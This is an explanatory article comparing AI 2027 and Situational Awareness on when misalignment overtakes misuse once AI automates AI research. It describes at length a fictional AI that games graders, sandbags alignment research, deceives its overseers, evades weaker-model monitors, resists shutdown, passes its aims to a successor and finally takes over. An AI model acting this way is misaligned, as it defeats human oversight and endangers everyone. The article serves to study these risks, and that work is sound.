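# Scenario forecasts in which misalignment becomes the main danger once AI automates AI research

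## Misuse, misalignment and what it means for one to overtake the other

Scenario forecasts of advanced AI are accounts of the near future, often dated month by month, in which AI systems match and then surpass people at mental work. In several of the best known, governments at first worry mostly about misuse, which means people using AI to do harm, such as terrorists making a pathogen or a rival state breaking into the power grid. Once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, the greater danger is misalignment, which means the systems have developed aims that nobody meant to give them. The crossover is the point at which the danger from misalignment exceeds the danger from misuse. Its timing depends on what "exceeds" means, which forecasters rarely specify.

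### The two main texts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. In late 2027 the story splits into two endings, and the company races on in one and slows down in the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the group, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and says it aimed for predictive accuracy rather than advice. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *50*, 2026), Lifland said they wrote it because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through what one would look like.

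The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' single most likely year at publication, but their medians were later. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one in five chance of faster progress.

Ten months earlier, in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness* to warn readers outside San Francisco of what he thought was coming. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm. His text is a 165-page series of essays, each of which can be read alone. He extrapolates trends in computing power and efficiency, then argues about the consequences for security and for rivalry with China, including a dangerous year after AI research is automated. Axios (2024),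 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the series useful and eye-opening but noted how much of it is speculation and projection. A reader looking for the point where misalignment overtakes misuse can identify a month in *AI 2027*, but has to look for a step in the argument in *Situational Awareness*.

### Who does the harm

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes the two by who has the bad intent, because defences against a hostile user differ from defences against a hostile system. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people.) In the paper's example of misuse, a hacker gets an AI system's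 help to attack critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that confidently gives answers it "knows" are wrong, and that survive human checking.

The scenarios depend on adversarial misalignment, a narrower and worse form of misalignment in which the system knows that its aims differ from its developers' and works against them. "Know" is meant very broadly here and includes a bias that training has instilled without anything like a plan behind it. A model that flatters its users is misaligned, but it would be adversarially misaligned if it quietly spoiled the research that would expose it.

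Plain accidents fall outside both categories. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They also concede that real cases can combine misuse and misalignment. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards.

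States can misuse AI too, although the usual examples are terrorists and hackers. A state can steal a model's weights, as China does in *AI 2027*, and then use the model against its enemies. It can also build or commission a model for attack. The DeepMind definition would exclude this second case, because it requires the user to go against the developer's wishes, and here the developer is willing. The wider definition includes it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also included states in an essay of January 2026. Gizmodo quoted his headings "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", which he separated from "autonomy risks", and Quartz reported that he was thinking especially of authoritarian governments.

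Power concentration, in which a small group uses advanced AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, is harder to classify. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives the example of a committee of company leaders and officials that oversees the project building superintelligence. If the AI is loyal to the committee, its members could hold on to power without heeding the law, the public or their former allies. One could reasonably call this misuse by insiders, since the AI does what its overseers want. But the danger from people would then grow with every gain in AI ability, and it would be much harder to find a point where misalignment overtakes misuse. Keeping power concentration separate lets readers see how this choice of definition affects the comparison.

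### From coder to superintelligence

Both texts depend on an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI ability that reinforces itself because AI does the research that improves AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides this process into milestones. The table summarizes their definitions and gives their dates in the scenario's race ending and how much each kind of AI speeds up research.

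| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the company's best coder but 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all the mental work of AI research, including the choice of what to study | August 2027 | 25 |
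| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, at a level vastly above the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The AI R&D progress multiplier compares a company that uses AI in its research with the same company if it were not allowed to. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week's work with AI achieves as much as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms. The authors estimate that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from more computing power instead, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers. If they would halve the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten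 times before researchers, human or not, ran into diminishing returns and physical limits.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they expect research overall to go only 5 times faster. Experiments would still take time to run, and somebody would still have to decide which ones are worth running and what the results mean. They call this skill research taste, and they expect it to be harder to automate than coding because it is harder to grade. The superhuman coder therefore lacks the judgement of the superhuman researcher, and *AI 2027* places the shift from misuse to misalignment as the main danger between these two stages.

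The dates are all uncertain. Even if the superhuman coder had arrived in March 2027, the forecast's 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) revised the sequence of milestones and added a new first one, the Automated Coder (AC). According to the plainest definition, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AC is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

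### Four meanings of "overtake"

A claim that misalignment overtakes misuse could be about attention, capability, outcome or probability, and the date it happens may differ for each, even within the same scenario.

Attention refers to which danger the people in the story focus on, as shown by what officials argue about or what a company's safety team tests for. It is the easiest of the four to identify in the text, but it is a poor guide to the danger itself because people can worry about the wrong thing. In the August 2027 section of *AI 2027*, a small group of officials plans for an AI that "goes rogue", and the government considers this unlikely.

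The two dangers can be compared by capability, meaning which could cause a catastrophe first. A model might be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon well before any model could outwit the company that runs it. By this measure, misuse will often come first, and it may still be a danger after misalignment becomes one.

If dangers are judged by outcome, the main danger is the one that decides the ending. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, a small committee gains control of the future, so power concentration is the stronger candidate. However, an author can write an ending decided by a danger that was improbable throughout the scenario.

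The two dangers can be compared by probability, meaning which is more likely to cause a catastrophe over a stated period. Someone dividing a budget between them would most want to know this, but a narrative scenario is badly suited to showing it.

Neither of the main texts charts misuse risk against misalignment risk, though *AI 2027* does chart computing power and the speed of automated researchers. A reader has to infer the crossover from what the characters fear and how the scenarios end, but these don't show how probable either risk was.

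An example with invented numbers shows how much the measure matters. Suppose misuse has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, while the chance from misalignment starts at 0.1% and quadruples each year.

| Year (all figures invented) | Misuse, this year | Misalignment, this year | Misuse, running total | Misalignment, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
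| 3 | 1% | 1.6% | 3% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1% | 6.4% | 4% | 8.5% |

Misalignment overtakes misuse in year three if we compare yearly risks, and in year four if we compare running totals (simple sums, which are close enough while the risks are small). So two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about when misalignment became the bigger danger.

If misalignment risk began ten times lower, at 0.01%, the yearly crossing would come two years later, in year five. It would also come in year five if misuse risk doubled every year instead of staying flat. If misuse risk quadrupled every year, as misalignment risk does, there would be no crossing, because misuse would stay ten times as likely for as long as the pattern held. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that misuse risk stays flat, and that assumption has to be defended.

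### What a scenario can show

A scenario presents an argument as a story, and writing it out tests whether each event could follow from the one before. Vague claims often fail this test. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The group had run into this problem with its own work. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which a delay of two or three months was not enough to make the AI safe, but could not come up with geopolitics that seemed realistic.

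The exercise cannot show how likely the chain is. Each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it (invented numbers again), the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky describes a 1982 experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations for any reason. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension at 0.47%, though any case of both is also a case of suspension. Their estimate was higher because the invasion supplied a cause, which made for a better story.

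*AI 2027* was written with this trade-off in mind. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the scenario's AI ends up with. He also pointed out the opposite problem, that a writer who picks the most likely event every month ends up with a story that is too calm. If something startling has a 3% chance of happening each month, to use his figure, leaving it out is the best guess for any one month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%.

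The low probability of the exact plot is therefore a weak objection to the crossover, which could happen without a Chinese theft or a company like OpenBrain. The strength of the objection depends on how many of the story's details the crossover requires. Agreement between scenarios is slight evidence that it requires few, but weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI and may share its assumptions.

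Some scenario writers don't say how likely their scenarios are. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, the British government's science office, GO-Science, offers five contrasting futures for testing policy and expects the real one to mix elements of each. The AI Futures Project made a forecast, which can be checked against events. In a mid-2026 update, it judged that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and it counted its prediction that China would merge its AI companies' efforts as a miss. This is a fair test of the early chapters, which rely largely on trends in computing power and benchmark scores. But the crossover comes in the later chapters, which the project says are much less grounded, and a good record on the speed of coding progress is only slight evidence about what goals an AI system will have.

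## AI 2027: the turn comes between automated coding and automated research

In *AI 2027*, misalignment becomes the main danger over roughly six months. OpenBrain, the story's leading American company, automates its coding in March 2027, and a month later its safety team shifts from guarding against misuse to worrying about the model's own goals. By September, OpenBrain has a model that is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. Misuse remains a danger in the meantime, with the story's worst warning about bioweapons coming in July.

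OpenBrain numbers its models, and each one helps build the next. The dates and multipliers below come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, except for the last two multipliers, which come from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their supplement gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, while the scenario gives it 4.

| Date | Model and milestone | Multiplier | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
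| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Could help terrorists design a bioweapon | Flatters researchers and lies in a few staged tests |
| January to February 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China steals the weights | Mostly aligned, but might survive on its own if it escaped |
| March to April 2027 | Agent-3, superhuman coder (SC) | 4 | Gets less attention, because Agent-3 stays in-house | Misaligned but not adversarial |
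| June to July 2027 | Agent-3 and the cheaper Agent-3-mini | 10 | Testers find that Agent-3-mini could guide amateurs towards a bioweapon | Agent-3 still does what looks good to its overseers |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | Officials fear cyberattacks and propaganda | A few officials plan for a rogue AI |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | No new event | Adversarial |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Not given | A leak reveals extreme bioweapons ability | Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
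| November 2027 | Agent-5, superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | No new event | Agent-5 serves Agent-4 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | No new event | Last month of plausible human control |

The authors date the superhuman AI researcher to August but introduce Agent-4, the model that fits the description, in their September chapter.

### Misuse before the superhuman coder

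The training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. It also knows enough biology to substantially help terrorists design a bioweapon. OpenBrain reassures the government that it has "aligned" the model to refuse malicious requests. At this point, alignment is supposed to protect against both misuse and misalignment, since a model that follows its developer's rules will also refuse to help terrorists.

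Those rules are in the Spec, short for model specification, which lists the goals and principles that should guide the model. OpenBrain can train Agent-1 on the Spec but cannot look inside the model to see whether the training worked, so its researchers look for lapses in behaviour. They find that Agent-1 often tells them what they want to hear, and that in a few staged tests it hides evidence of its failures so that it will get a better rating. None of this is very dangerous, because Agent-1 is still bad at even simple tasks if they take many steps.

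OpenBrain's executives worry more about theft. If China stole Agent-1's weights in early 2026, it could speed up its own research by nearly 50%. Chinese intelligence expects to get away with only one such theft, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model.

They wait for Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. When OpenBrain shows it to the government in February 2027, officials are most interested in cyberwarfare. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and then China steals Agent-2's weights. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft is based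 on a separate paper, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimated how well the leading American and Chinese projects would protect their models and how likely an AI would be to gain control of the servers it runs on.

The theft is the biggest act of misuse that people commit in the story before the vote, but it matters mostly because it shortens America's lead. In September DeepCent, China's leading company, is only two months behind, and that gap becomes the main argument for continuing with Agent-4 despite the warnings. The theft therefore does much of its harm by making misalignment harder to deal with, which a comparison that counted it only as misuse would miss.

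An early sign of danger from the AI itself comes in January, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and "wanted" to survive and copy itself, it might be able to, though nobody knows how well it would fare after a few weeks. AI 2027 stresses that the test measures ability and shows nothing about what the model would want, and it describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. The ability to act alone appears before the superhuman coder and months before any model has a motive to use it.

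### What changes in April, and what happens in July

In March, two advances make Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2, a superhuman coder. One is a way of reasoning without words. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better answers out of a model, by letting it think for longer or running many copies together, and then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less computing power. OpenBrain then repeats the process with the new model. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, partly because people still have to choose the experiments.

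AI 2027 comes closest to an explicit crossover at the start of its April chapter. OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, so its safety team puts less emphasis on the usual defences against misuse and tries to prevent the model from developing misaligned goals. Misuse becomes less of a concern only because of that plan. If OpenBrain had put Agent-3 on sale in April, the team would have had to deal with both dangers.

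Automated coding gives the team more reason to worry about Agent-3's goals. Agent-3 knows more about machine learning than most people and works much faster, and people need several days to check what it does in one. The team plans to align Agent-3 with existing methods, verify that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align the next model. The alignment partly succeeds and the verification is inconclusive, but the company has started on the third step anyway.

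Very few people are involved in this change of focus. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, 200 OpenBrain researchers know the full extent of Agent-2's capabilities at the start of the year. Of these, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment. In May the government requires security clearances, and some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs or their access because officials fear they might become whistleblowers.

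Misuse becomes a concern again in July. Rival American companies release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3 at a tenth of the cost. A week before the release, OpenBrain lets outside evaluators test the model. One of them retrains it on publicly available biological data and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs towards a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain still releases the model, which resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) so well that terrorists can't get much out of it while it runs on the company's servers.

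Agent-3 could presumably have given the same help in April that Agent-3-mini gave in the July test, because the smaller model gets its abilities from the larger one. That weakens the case for a clean order, even though the April decision was about Agent-3, which does stay in-house, and Agent-3-mini is a separate product. The safety team's calm about misuse also depended on who had access to the model, and China had shown five months before the July test that it could get access to the previous one.

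### How training produces Agent-4's aims

In AI 2027, Agent-3 tells white lies and Agent-4 plots against its developers. The AI Futures Project describes in some detail how training could lead from white lies to plotting, and calls this account its best-guess speculation.

A new model starts out as a text predictor, with a good grasp of human ideas and no fixed goals. OpenBrain then trains it to behave as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and in the scenario this works. The problem comes from the long training on difficult tasks that follows, because this training mostly rewards success. In *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement on the models' goals, about 95% of research effort and experimental compute goes into making the AI better at its tasks, and only a small remainder is aimed specifically at alignment.

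Honesty hinders success when a misleading answer scores better than a truthful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model which has failed at a task scores 0 for admitting it, 1 for a false claim of success that the grader believes, and −2 for a lie that the grader catches. If the grader catches a share *p* of lies, the average score for lying is (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1 − 3*p*. Lying therefore scores better than admitting failure whenever the grader catches fewer than a third of the lies. A bigger penalty would lower that threshold, but it wouldn't help on questions where the grader never catches a lie.

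OpenBrain's researchers can tell true answers from false ones on well-defined machine learning problems, so they can train Agent-3 to be honest about these, and it passes their tests. Nobody can check whether its answers to philosophical questions reflect its real assessment, and on those it tells users what they want to hear. When asked about the AI race, it gives a measured reply that suits the company. Researchers catch it lying less often as honesty training continues, which could mean either that it is becoming more honest or that it is getting better at lying.

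Meanwhile the model's aims shift. It may come to understand "honest" more loosely, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Gathering information, building up resources and impressing people help with almost any task, so researchers call them instrumentally convergent goals. The model first pursues them in order to be a good assistant. Working out each time why they serve that purpose takes computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and the model comes to pursue these goals for their own sake. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who treats regulations as an annoying constraint on making a profit.

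Kokotajlo supports the idea of drifting goals with an experiment on a tiny neural network. Researchers trained it to find cheese in small mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had scored equally well in training, so training did not determine which goal the network would learn. This shows that the problem can occur, but a toy network is very weak evidence of how often it will occur in large models, or of which goals they will learn. Kokotajlo also gives a counter-argument, which is that the goals in the Spec would score highly too, so the model might learn those.

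At this point OpenBrain might still notice what was happening, but it has lost its best means of doing so. Models in 2025 reasoned largely in text that people could read. Each step added one token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. That choice carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits of information, which is roughly the size of one number inside the model. Agent-3 passes several thousand such numbers back to itself at each step, so it might convey more than 1,000 times as much. People cannot read these numbers, so they have to ask the model for a summary or use crude tools to inspect its internal states.

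They also rely on weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Agent-2 helps people monitor Agent-3, and Agent-3 then helps train and test Agent-4. By then Agent-4 has its own internal language, which is as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people, and a good sense of what will impress its supervisor. The Agent-3 copies make some attempt to align Agent-4 with the Spec. They fail for much the same reasons as the humans, since they can't reliably tell success from failure and nobody in charge will accept a less capable model for the sake of safety. The remaining hope is that Agent-4 can supervise itself, but this fails and nobody notices.

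Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. These aims belong mainly to the group of 300,000 copies. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the group protects itself much as a human organization would. It cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about insects' preferences. It is adversarial because it understands how its aims differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to deceive the company to achieve them.

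Of the steps in this account, the reward for success and the difficulty of checking honesty would apply to almost any system trained in this way. Unreadable reasoning is a specific technical prediction, and the loss of effective supervision depends on how fast each model overtakes its predecessor. The final choice of goals is the most speculative part, and the authors disagreed about it. Kokotajlo's supplement includes their estimates of how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Lifland gave the written Spec 40%, Kokotajlo gave it 25% and Larsen only 5%. For instrumentally convergent goals and other stand-ins for what the training rewards, Larsen said 80% and the other two 50%. (The figures can add up to more than 100%, because a model can have several goals.)

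### Why an automated researcher has no need to escape

Agent-4 stays where it is, whereas many older stories about misaligned AI begin with its escape. It does most of its work as instructed but holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. It also uses its position to plan Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the Spec but will serve Agent-4 instead.

Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast why the AI stays inside the company instead of escaping. An escaped AI would have few computer chips to run on, because the leading companies control most of them, and it would soon fall behind the AIs still inside. It might also get caught, and people would then rally against it. An AI that stayed would keep its chips, and it would be so useful that the company, and then the government, would hand it more and more decisions. It could then steer the most powerful people in the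 world.

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder carries out experiments that people have chosen, and people still decide how to build the next model. Once the AI makes those choices too, it can pass its own aims on to its successor, which is why so much in the story depends on the automation of research. Hackers and terrorists gain no comparable power when the company automates research.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that if aligning an AI is so hard for humans, it ought to be hard for Agent-4 too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably related, and recalled that Agent-4 deliberately slows down some capabilities research to give itself time. But he guessed that Agent-4 could put at least 1,000 times as much effort into the problem as the human researchers, allowing for quality. This follows from the story's numbers, with 300,000 fast copies against about ten human specialists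 and their Agent-3 assistants. He also conjectured that it might be easier to pass on goals a model already has than to instil different ones, but said he was fairly uncertain about this.

OpenBrain's large lead over its American competitors also helps the plan. With three evenly matched companies, an AI that captured one of them might have only a third of the government's ear, as Filan put it. Lifland thought the government might still come to trust a single winner, but he wasn't sure. He also said that by the time of the interview, the team thought a close race was more likely than the story's one-company lead. This change in view weakens the case for this route to a takeover more than the case that Agent-4 would be misaligned.

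### The October vote

In September, testers find evidence of Agent-4's deception. When they add random noise to some copies of the model, those copies do better on certain alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed copies had been using some of their ability to do the work badly. Tools that look for suspicious patterns in its internal states also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover at odd moments. But these tools have raised false alarms before, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. The alignment researchers write a memo arguing that the findings together suggest the model is working against the company. They want to pause Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says it is very plausible that nobody would have caught such scheming.

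In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The article also reveals that Agent-4 did extremely well in tests of its ability to help with bioweapons. Foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, alarmed by the AI, job losses and OpenBrain's power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

The concerned researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project depends on it, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if the company keeps trusting it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military force, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario adds that the decision-makers would lose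 a lot of power if they slowed down.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (In the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 the other way, so two changed votes separate the endings.) OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem.

### The race ending

Agent-4's goals are a jumble of drives that it cannot fully describe, so it builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are not capable enough to do this well, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 is also better at office politics than any group of people, and it makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence.

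By December, senior officials and military leaders are taking Agent-5's advice. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence gradually instead. "AI 2027" comments that this was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have controlled their own future. Lifland likewise told AXRP that the point of no return came in late 2027.

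Agent-5 is entirely misaligned, but nothing looks wrong when OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028. A safety case has shown that it would always refuse malicious requests, and a footnote by the AI Futures Project confirms that this safety case, at least, is true. OpenBrain has thus solved misuse by its customers without aligning the model. Training that stops a model from helping terrorists may do nothing about the model's own goals, so "aligned" no longer covers both refusing misuse and having the right goals, as it seemed to in late 2025.

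The new AI then directs a rapid build-up of factories, robots and weapons in special economic zones. China's leading AI is also misaligned. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their systems with a joint successor meant to serve both nations, but the deal is really between the two AIs. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

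The AI in the story kills humanity with a bioweapon, the kind of weapon officials had feared terrorists would use AI to make. Under the usual definitions this is misalignment rather than misuse, because the intent is the AI's own. The two dangers still share some of their means, so measures that make an engineered pathogen less deadly, such as better detection and protective equipment, would help against either, though perhaps not much against an opponent this capable. Ironically, because no AI-enabled bioweapon had appeared by late 2027, people in the story dismiss those who warn about Agent-5 as repeating the same false alarm.

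### Dating the crossover by each measure

In AI 2027, misalignment becomes a main concern for different groups at different times. OpenBrain's safety team turns to it in April, just after the superhuman coder arrives, but the government takes longer. In August most officials are thinking about China, nuclear deterrence and cyberwarfare, and even the small group that plans for a rogue AI worries mainly that it will ally itself with a foreign adversary. The AI Futures Project adds in a footnote that defence officials aren't especially concerned about what such an AI could do alone. They are used to human enemies and still think of misalignment in those terms. Misalignment becomes one of the government's main worries only after the leak in October, and even then it competes for attention with jobs and OpenBrain's power.

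The order is different if the dangers are dated by what the models could do. By July, one model could help terrorists destroy civilization if they obtained its weights. The first model that could plausibly seize power for itself is Agent-5 in December, and even then people could probably stop it. Agent-4 might have managed something serious in September, but AI 2027 doesn't have it try. On these dates, misuse could cause a global catastrophe about five months before misalignment could. The gap is longer if, as seems likely, the full Agent-3 already had the same knowledge of biology in March.

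Judged by outcome, misalignment is the greater danger in the race ending, and the October vote decides whether that ending happens. By then the superhuman researcher has arrived and the superintelligent one is a month away. The loss of control at the end of 2027 matters more for the date than the deaths in 2030, because people would have lost control whether or not the AI went on to kill them. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50%, and told AXRP that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He argued that such an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive, and that it might care about them slightly.

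AI 2027 gives no probabilities for the two dangers, so a date for the crossover in this sense has to come from elsewhere. It can't be inferred from the fact that no terrorist in the story uses an AI to start a pandemic. By Lifland's reasoning about startling events, a story built from the most likely event each month would leave out such an attack even if the risk of misuse were serious throughout. Adversarial misalignment is in the story because the authors thought it the most likely result of the training they describe.

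### How sure the authors are

The AI Futures Project considers its forecast less grounded after 2026, because it can't simply extend existing trends once AI speeds up the research behind them. The authors add a second warning at the October vote, where they have to guess the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. All the events relevant to the crossover come after the first warning, and the whole race ending also comes after the second.

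In AI 2027, the AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The authors thought this might happen about five times faster or slower. If the same factor applied to the five months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, the safety team would have either about one month or about two years to align Agent-4. Events might happen in the same order either way, but two years would allow far more time for testing and for governments to negotiate.

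Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers working alone would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and that help from AI would reduce this to about four months. But they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest to automate. In that case the company might never have a model like Agent-3, which is good enough to be useful but too limited to plot. The new model might not be adversarial at first, since Agent-4's aims come from additional training as well as greater ability.

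AI 2027's forecast of alignment rests on less analysis than its forecast of research speed. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the progression from flattery to scheming in a few whiteboard sessions. Misalignment was the team's median view before they began, and they had no quantitative model of it comparable to the one for research speed. He described himself as generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. Because the reasoning about goals is less precise than the monthly dates in the table, someone could accept every date and still reject Agent-4's hostility, and with it the crossover.

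Much also depends on whether people can read the models' reasoning. AI 2027 says that, to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had put wordless reasoning into its best models as of April 2025, probably because it made training less efficient for too little gain. It forecasts that this tradeoff will look much better by April 2027. If it doesn't, models might still learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or in English that looks harmless but carries hidden messages. But AI 2027 accepts that the first AIs to automate research might think in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story importantly different and more hopeful. Readable reasoning would not by itself remove the reward for deception. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to readable reasoning and gets a model that is still misaligned but can no longer plot unseen.

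## Situational Awareness: a dangerous year after research is automated

Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects misalignment to become much more dangerous once AI does AI research, but not to become the main danger. In *Situational Awareness*, the turning point is the automated AI researcher, a system that can do the whole job of a researcher or engineer at a leading AI company, which he expected around 2027 or 2028. Over the following year or so, people would go from AI systems they can supervise to systems they can't understand, and the methods that controlled the earlier systems would stop working. He worries more about the new weapons that governments and terrorists could have soon afterwards.

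### Extrapolating to an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, which are factors of ten. A 100-fold increase is two OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half of one. He applies this measure to effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a definition from the research group Epoch, which defines an increase in effective compute as the increase in scale that would match a model's performance if nobody had found better methods. For example, if a company uses ten times the computing power and a new method that needs a tenth as much for the same result, effective compute rises 100-fold.

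In the opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He counts 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and compares the change to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 in the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

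He also expected large gains from what he calls unhobbling, which means removing limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equates to a few minutes of human work, and millions of tokens would be like several months. A model that could think coherently for that long and use a computer as people do would be more like a remote colleague than a chatbot.

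Another jump as big as the last one would probably take AI from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert. This is the least rigorous step in the extrapolation, because the school ages are only an analogy, while Aschenbrenner can estimate the orders of magnitude from public data. He says the error bars are large and that progress could stall if companies ran out of internet text to train on.

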